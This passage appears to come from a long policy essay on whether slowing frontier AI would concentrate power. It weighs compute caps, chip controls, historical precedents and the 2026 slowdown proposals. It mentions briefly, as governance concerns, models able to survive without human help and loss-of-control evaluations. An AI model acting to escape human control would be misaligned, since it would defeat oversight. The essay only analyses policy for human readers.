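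Washington's intervention in June 2026 is only weak evidence that racing leads to state control. Officials blocked Anthropic's models because of a hacking risk and lifted the controls within weeks. The episode does show that growing capability can prompt the government to intervene even without a declared race, so a slowdown would postpone some interventions.

The case against racing also depends on how decisive a lead would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that even an intelligence explosion would let the leader dominate its rivals, who might steal its models or attack its systems first. If that is right, the main argument for racing is weaker, and so is the danger that the winner's government would become all-powerful. But if a lead would be decisive, the winner could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*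 (2026) warns, and Caplan's fear of losing free foreign rivals would apply.

Slowing AI doesn't always remove the reason for a takeover, because a government could centralise AI in order to slow it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a single national project could extend America's lead and so create "breathing room". Such a project would probably absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones, so power would be highly concentrated even if research moved slowly. Katzke and Futerman favour an international agreement that each side can verify, because each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Such an agreement would remove the need to win, but governments would have to inspect the largest AI projects.

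### What the extra time could buy

Courts and legislatures work much more slowly than AI companies. Judge Lin suspended one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic within weeks, but took nearly six months to strike it down. If AI progress became ten times faster, a lawsuit of that length would span about five years of progress at today's pace. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, so very fast progress favours the executive over the institutions that check it.

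*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the same problem with the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

Chan and colleagues say that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, so work on them has to begin before the most capable systems arrive. A legislature could use the time to decide what officials may do with AI and require government AI systems to follow the law. It could also buy AI tools for its own oversight. Newspapers and civil society groups could get models good enough to detect and document abuses. The public could debate how much power to give these systems while it can still refuse them. Countries and companies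 might also find it easier to agree to share power while none of them knows who will win.

Governments could use the same months to tighten their control. The surveillance methods that worked in China didn't need frontier models, so slowing the frontier wouldn't stop police from installing more cameras or linking more databases. Officials could also write uneven rules for the slowdown. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers might let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. In the six-month model, that would cap the followers, and the favoured company's lead would grow every month.

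When asked in the interview, Kokotajlo said transparency would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator either. He still thinks slowing down and letting others catch up is better than a secret race, in which a few people could become dictators before anyone noticed. His comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that the president's opponents would use the extra time at least as well as the president would. They might in a country with working courts and contested elections, but China's government already controls what the public can debate, so extra time alone would do much less to limit its power.

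### Would waiting require harsher controls?

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if a government waits until AI is clearly dangerous before stepping in, restraint could become much more intrusive or even impossible. He proposes forbidding training above a set amount of compute, gathering AI chips into monitored data centres and restricting research that would undermine the limit. Other countries would verify all of these measures.

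He relies on the difference between training and running a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. So once a dangerous model exists, governments have far more places to watch.

| Situation when governments act | What they would have to monitor |
|---|---|
| No dangerous model exists, and training one takes a huge cluster | Large data centres, chip production and some research |
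| Small or linked clusters can train one | Smaller clusters, and perhaps internet traffic |
| A developer has already trained one | What chips are running, even in small clusters, and whether copies have leaked |
| The public has a copy | Potentially anyone with suitable hardware, which may be impossible |

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option of restraint and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are better training methods, entirely new approaches to AI, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive without human help. Governments can't make people forget a more efficient method or prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

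Barnett's argument is a serious answer to the objection that a slowdown needs an overbearing state. If a government is going to restrain AI eventually, it can probably do so less intrusively while the chips are in a few buildings. But the argument is weaker if restraint never becomes necessary, because the monitoring system would then serve no purpose and officials could misuse it. Barnett also admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so he recommends acting early, which could justify controls at almost any time.

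Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is also broad. It covers any model that could substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. He assumes that existing systems fall outside the definition and that people could keep using them. But AI already does about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, so a cautious official might decide that the definition covers existing systems and start monitoring how people use them.

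Some of the preparations he recommends would concentrate control now. He calls the narrow chip supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to keep it narrow, limit direct chip sales to small buyers, and require new chips to report their location constantly. Small buyers could still rent computing time from large cloud companies, but a government could order those companies to cut them off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead recommends spreading data centres and essential chip suppliers across democratic countries. As a compromise, several trusted countries could each host large, monitored sites. This would do more to prevent a monopoly by one government than to limit each government's power over its own developers.

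Barnett's restrictions on research also conflict with the hope that rivals will catch up. Better methods let a small company match a capped model for less money, but they also make it easier to exceed the cap in secret. If governments suppress those methods to keep the cap enforceable, they keep the cost of entry high. If they allow the research, they have to enforce the cap on ever smaller clusters, though a short slowdown could end before that became necessary.

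## What have past controls on powerful technologies done to concentration?

Governments have long restricted powerful technologies, and four cases bear on the claim that slowing AI concentrates power. Only the limits on selling AI chips to China were meant to hold back AI. The other three show how restricting a valuable technology affected the number of holders.

| Case | What governments restricted | Who was exempt | Holders before | Holders afterwards |
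|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bomb material, designs and, from 1968, new weapon states | The American military; later, five recognised weapon states | One state in 1945, five by 1964 | Nine states, no private owners |
| Cryptography | Exports of strong encryption | Spy agencies and, in part, banks | A few governments | Anyone with a phone |
| Personal data in Europe | Collecting and sharing it | National security agencies; websites without European users | Google, Facebook and many small suppliers | The same, with the two giants' share briefly larger |
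| AI chips | Sales of the best chips and chipmaking machines to China | American firms and most allies | Any developer with the money | Mostly American firms, though Chinese models remain competitive |

### The bomb at home

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the state the most complete monopoly any democracy has held over a technology in peacetime. A five-member civilian commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers lawfully produced, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could build an atomic weapon without the commission's permission, and Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making their fuel. The secrecy rules covered "all data" on these subjects, whoever had discovered it, and anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death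 penalty.

The Act took little away from private companies, because none of them had a bomb. The Army had built it during the war, using contractors, and Congress moved the monopoly from the Army to civilian control. With AI, private companies reached the frontier first, so a similar law today would have to take something from them.

Congress worried about concentration among firms, so it told the Atomic Energy Commission to refuse any civilian licence that might foster a monopoly, and to distribute enough nuclear material for widespread independent research. But the government still needed contractors. General Electric ran its plutonium plant at Hanford, and Westinghouse designed the reactor for its first nuclear submarine.

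In 1954 Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. General Electric and Westinghouse later built most of America's nuclear power stations. The years of state monopoly probably gave them a head start, and exempting military work from an AI slowdown might give military contractors the same advantage. But General Electric and Westinghouse were also the country's two largest makers of electrical equipment, so they might have led the market anyway.

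### The bomb abroad

The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years. A 1949 intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. The 1946 Act shut out Britain, which had sent scientists to the wartime project, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Secrecy delayed rivals a little, but it also gave Britain, an ally, a reason to build a bomb independently.

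The United States had meanwhile offered to give up its nuclear monopoly on certain conditions. American advisers proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants and materials. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added that violators must face punishment that no country could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to ban the bomb first and discuss inspection later. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept controls while the United States had nuclear weapons, which the United States refused to give up until controls were working.

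Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, much as China's *Global Times* condemned Amodei's essay eighty years later. The United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. Better drafting might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

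The two governments eventually agreed on something less ambitious, the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. It recognised as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. Every other country that joined promised not to acquire them. The five agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

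President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. At the start of 2026, nine countries had nuclear weapons, about 12,187 in total, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. The controls did much less to restrain countries that already had them. By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other. Limiting who may hold a technology can still leave existing holders free to accumulate more of it.

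It is hard to tell how much the treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But a government that doesn't want a bomb loses nothing by signing, so the treaty may not be the reason. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the others found mixed results or no clear link.

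In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join. They estimated the chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. If each year were independent, the chances over ten years would be about 11 percent and 50 percent. CSIS considers their estimate the most credible available, but governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the researchers could not match countries on this, the most important factor.

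Several other forces also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States protected allies that didn't build them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in its own bloc. Exporters tightened their rules after India's 1974 test, Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and many leaders came to see the weapons as shameful or useless. Asterisk gives the most weight to this change in leaders' views. If it's right, the nuclear case is a weak precedent for AI, since few governments regard AI as shameful and nearly all want its benefits.

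### How governments lost cryptography

Cryptography was also concentrated at first, but ended up nearly the opposite. Into the 1970s, a few intelligence agencies knew far more about codes than anyone else. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis worked out around 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

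Secrecy preserved the agency's lead only briefly. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in 1976, and three mathematicians at MIT announced a method equivalent to Cocks's a year later. A government that classifies its employees' discovery can't stop outsiders from making the same discovery independently.

The NSA had more success in shaping the public's tools. When IBM designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard in 1977, the agency pressed for a 48-bit key instead of IBM's 64, according to its own declassified history, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made the cipher 256 times easier to break by trying every key. The NSA also influenced the cipher's internal tables, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics learned that the tables resisted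 a powerful attack that outsiders hadn't known about when the cipher was designed. The agency had strengthened the cipher against everyone else while keeping the key short enough that a very rich attacker might eventually break it.

American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export only products with keys of about 40 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

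In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach with the voluntary Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly while two government agencies each held half of a spare key. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption by trying tens of thousands of values for a short checksum. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000.

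Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions this attempt to limit cryptography as an example of society managing a new technology's risks. That description is too favorable, because the limits failed. Programmers could copy encryption software for free, and when officials objected to the privacy program PGP leaving the country electronically, its supporters printed the code as a book and exported the book. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software firms were losing foreign customers to competitors that faced no such rules. Courts had also begun to treat computer code as speech.

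Leicht attributes the government's defeat to the technology, which he calls too "mercurial" to grasp. The commercial pressure probably mattered as much. Officials also found substitutes for the control they had lost. Leaks in 2013 raised strong suspicions that the NSA had put a back door into a published standard for generating random numbers. The agency's reported request to AI companies in December 2026 shows that it still wants a say over cryptography research. Private citizens became able to keep secrets while the state kept its specialists.

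### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing in May 2018, is a test of whether a costly rule favours large firms. It limits how organisations collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Economists could measure its effects because anyone who visits a website can see which suppliers it connects to.

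Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, as if from France. They recorded every outside vendor that supplied a site with adverts, visitor statistics, hosting or similar services. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15 percent.

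Sites mostly kept the big suppliers. Among those that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google. Concentration, measured by the HHI, rose 17 percent that week across all vendors and 25 percent among advertising vendors. Without Google and Facebook, it fell by 6 percent, so those two companies accounted for the entire increase. Both still lost customers, with the share of sites using Facebook's tools dropping from 49.8 to 45 percent, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more.

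| Measure | Before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

The percentages make the change look larger than it was. An HHI of 146 is equivalent to about 68 equal-sized vendors, and an HHI of 171 to about 58. Both are far below the level that worries American regulators. But this measure combines companies that don't compete with each other. In visitor statistics alone, where Google dominated, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

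Most of the increase disappeared within seven months. In advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, concentration was still about 6 percent higher at the end of the year than before enforcement. This decline may reflect weak enforcement more than the law itself, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues also had no comparison group, because the law affected sites everywhere that had European visitors. The number of vendors had already been growing by about 6 percent a year, which could hide a lasting effect. The researchers therefore trust the one-week result most.

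Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and likewise found fewer connections to vendors and more concentration. Sites with audiences outside Europe also reduced their connections, although the law didn't bind them.

Johnson and colleagues' evidence suggests that website owners preferred large vendors, perhaps because these had better products or seemed legally safer. Concentration rose about as much on sites without consent software as on sites with it, which counts against the popular explanation that users might agree more readily to share data with a company they know. Similarly, exempting small developers from an AI safety law would not stop a nervous hospital or bank from choosing the biggest developer.

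The effect on phone apps looks more severe. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was ready.

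The disappearance of apps doesn't by itself mean higher concentration, because losing apps that nobody uses hardly changes the market shares of the rest. But the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law also kept out products that people would have wanted. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the lower rate of entry would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. That estimate comes from an economic model, and the study had few apps unaffected by the law to use for comparison.

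The GDPR's effects suggest that broad rules can quickly favour large firms, and that the damage can outlast the initial shock where newcomers are deterred. However, the GDPR was not meant to slow software development, and it provides little evidence about state power because governments did not take over any of the business that small firms lost.

### Chips for China

American export controls on AI chips are the closest precedent, and Amodei's plan for pacing AI includes similar strict limits. In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed weaker versions to stay under the limit, and officials tightened the rules a year later. The Trump administration blocked another weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025, then allowed it that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December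 2025 it agreed to sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 percent.

The controls left China with far fewer chips than the United States. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent, though the database covers only a fraction of the world's total. China's domestic industry could not make up the difference. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions of more powerful ones. The founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

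The models are much closer than the chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's weakened chips, at a cost of about $5.6 million for the final run, and by mid-2026 Chinese and open-weight developers trailed the American leaders by only a few months. Better methods can account for much of that. At the efficiency gains that Peter Barnett cites, 3- to 60-fold a year, a developer with the same methods and a fifth of the leader's compute would need between 5 and 18 months to reach the leader's current level:

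Delay in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

The actual lag is at or below the bottom of that range, so Chinese developers probably also benefit from copying, from smuggled or rented chips, or from spending a larger share of their compute on their best models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Companies could also keep using chips they had bought before the controls.

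Akimitsu's index of concentration by nationality rose sharply between 2023 and 2026 as China and the United States gained share from the rest of the world. Together they produced 90 percent of frontier models in 2025. No two countries could have produced more than 77 percent in 2023, when the index was 2,977, because two shares that add up to *T* percent contribute at least *T*²/2 to the index. The controls did not cause the rise by pushing China out, since China produced more models than the United States in 2025. Most of the countries that lost share could still buy the chips.

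Among chipmakers, the controls may even have reduced concentration. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent, and later that year he said it had fallen to zero. He was lobbying against the controls, but a ban on the leading supplier does help its local competitors. It is less clear whether the controls also encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models. A developer with too few chips to serve customers worldwide has a reason to let them run the model themselves, but it might publish anyway, because publishing is a cheap way to win users from better-known rivals.

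China's chip shortage limits how many copies of a model it can run more than its access to a good model, so export controls do little to prevent police surveillance. They might do more to limit automated research or cyberattacks, which would need large numbers of AI agents.

In the United States, export controls gave the executive branch more power. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used an export authority that officials had spent years expanding with China in mind.

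### Where AI fits

Training frontier AI is more like producing bomb material than writing software, because it depends on equipment that officials can find and suppliers can withhold. The other ingredients, data and algorithms, are practically impossible to control, according to CyberScoop. But an inspector who finds enriched uranium knows roughly what it's for, while the same data centre can be used to design medicines or plan a cyberattack. Asterisk adds that specialists don't yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe, so AI inspectors would not know what to look for.

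Once a model is published, nobody can recall the copies, as happened with PGP. Leicht is right that AI's dependence on large infrastructure gives governments control they never had over cryptography, but that control lasts only until a developer releases the model's parameters or someone steals them. Controls could therefore keep the newest models in few hands for months while older ones spread. The commercial pressure that helped loosen controls on encryption is also stronger for AI, because far more businesses want AI.

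There is less precedent for an agreement among rivals. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Its alternative is an international monopoly, essentially what Baruch offered. More hopefully, Asterisk notes that the nuclear rules began weak and became strong over about three decades, as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme forced governments to act. Governments may not have that long to strengthen rules on AI.

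Four cases are too few to show how often controls concentrate power. If each control had a 50 percent chance of concentrating power, at least three out of four would do so 31 percent of the time. Even four out of four would be weak evidence, since a true rate of 47 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty. These calculations also assume a random sample, but these cases were chosen because they are famous or easy to measure. No one can observe what would have happened in any of them without the controls. The chip controls, the most relevant case, are only four years old, and Washington has changed them repeatedly.

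## How do the main slowdown proposals differ in whom they empower?

The American chip controls needed only one government's decision, but slowing AI itself requires someone to judge how fast is too fast. The proposals made since 2023 would give that job to company executives, judges, a federal agency, a new cabinet department or a group of governments.

### Leaving the pace to the companies

In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for all AI labs to join a public, verifiable six-month pause in training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't do so quickly. No leading lab stopped. The letter didn't say who would inspect the labs or decide when training could resume, and it didn't mention armed forces.

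Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan that month had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him explaining that he wanted companies to start setting standards together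 voluntarily because laws take time. Until those laws arrived, the companies would set the limits on their own progress.

The commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation, however sincere its leaders are. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers around them earn will eventually apply for a job at the company, and one who earns as much will probably depend on the industry's investors. He expects the relationship between evaluators and companies to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

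Karpf is right about the incentives, but he overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation. Amodei already wanted governments to make evaluators compulsory in September. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes him as adding in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Competition law may prevent the companies from agreeing on a pace. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that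 safety work did not have to wait for one.

American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and rivals who say similar things in public haven't necessarily made one. The companies' later behaviour also doesn't look much like that of a cartel. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic postponed training its next model. The subscribers would have a stronger case if the companies carried out Amodei's second step, an explicit agreement on limits, without a waiver.

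An antitrust waiver would protect the companies but give officials new power over them, because officials could attach conditions to it or revoke it. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

President Trump preferred to leave the companies in charge without slowing them down. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new term for AI, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and a committee of independent directors would receive all the reports.

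The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The president's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from competition law, and all four companies in the antitrust suit signed the accord.

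The accord says that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into laws or regulations, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but he didn't name its members or explain its powers. For now, the accord leaves every decision about the pace of AI development with the leading firms.

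### From a judge to an agency

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

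In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models away from the public with a letter it never published. Under the draft, officials would have had to persuade a judge first. Safety advocates disliked this requirement, but it would have protected companies against an overbearing government. A court can issue an emergency order within days, but it can't easily judge a danger that only specialists understand, and waiting until the danger is "imminent" might be too late for a model that someone could steal or copy.

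The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In June, the company had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed giving officials much more power. He set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

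1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it, and they report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
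4. A much more capable new model may not help to build later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Amodei would require a government to follow a defined administrative process to block a model. This is better than an unpublished letter, but an agency would make the first decision, whereas the leaked draft required a judge's agreement. Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules. This would spread the power to slow AI among fifty states, but a company blocked by the federal government could not avoid the block by moving to another state.

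The waiting period limits how often a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, which would allow at most 26 cycles a year even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait at most four.

The rule's effect on competition would depend on its wording. Anthropic's version covers new models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied it, a company whose latest model only matched the leader's could use that model for research immediately, and the leader would lose some of its advantage. If officials compared each model with the same company's previous one, all companies would wait equally and followers would gain much less. The agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than the wait itself. An official who extended the wait for one company but not its competitor could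 decide which of them led the industry, and the decision might look like routine caution.

The capability thresholds in the fifth principle also leave room for discretion. Amodei prefers them to compute caps but proposes no values, and would let a qualified agency set them, such as CAISSI, the government's AI-testing body. Capability is closer to what people fear, but developers often can't predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas they can calculate whether it will exceed a compute cap. Governments have used compute as a proxy for this reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under capability thresholds, a company could spend a billion dollars on a model and then have to wait for officials to say whether it was legal.

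Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave and none on the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. None of the five principles limits what the government itself may do with AI. Ojha writes in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that Amodei had proposed such limits in June, including limits on domestic autonomous weapons, restrictions on data brokers and safeguards on government use of AI. But Congress could pass the rules for companies without passing the rules for officials.

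Satisfying both Le Pogam and Karpf is hard because giving evaluators and regulators legal authority makes them harder for companies to ignore, but also more useful to a president who wants to punish a company.

Zvi supports most of the plan but doubts that it would change company behaviour as much as it seems it would. He thinks a company could satisfy a legal duty to report risks without revealing much, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with California's law alongside its existing policy. He also reports that the labs haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. If he is right, companies would keep considerable practical control, because officials would depend on them for information.

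Anthropic has begun applying parts of the plan to itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would halve its lead. A company that delays training on its own thus lets competitors catch up, which spreads capability. Holding back releases is less welcome because it widens the gap between what a company's staff can use and what the public can. Anthropic describes these measures as experiments, so it can drop them.

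### A new department

Of the main slowdown proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the executive the most power at home. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September. Sanders said they couldn't let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". The Act would permanently forbid AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could overpower humanity.

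The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientists would advise the department but wouldn't run it.

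The compute threshold is low. GPT-4, the model that the 2023 letter treated as the limit, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice as many. DeepSeek's V3 gives an idea of the cost. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters active at once, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, so a run at the pause's threshold, three times as large, would cost about $17 million. The pause would therefore stop many companies that are far behind the leaders as well as the leaders themselves, which would preserve the leaders' advantage.

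A separate provision would hurt the leading companies more. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Read literally, then, the bill would make it a crime for the leading companies to keep their best models. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs.

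Officials would probably enforce such a broad ban selectively. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A president whose officials could prosecute almost any leading developer, or refuse it a charter, would have little need to own one. The bill would give the American government the general veto it now lacks.

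The pause also has no fixed end. A president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by appointing people friendly to the industry, writing weak rules and declaring the work finished. The Senate could also prolong it by rejecting nominees.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. When asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the phrase once without defining it. A narrower law might need fewer officials, but someone would still have to decide when AI that writes most of a company's code has begun to build its own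 successor.

### Sharing control with other countries

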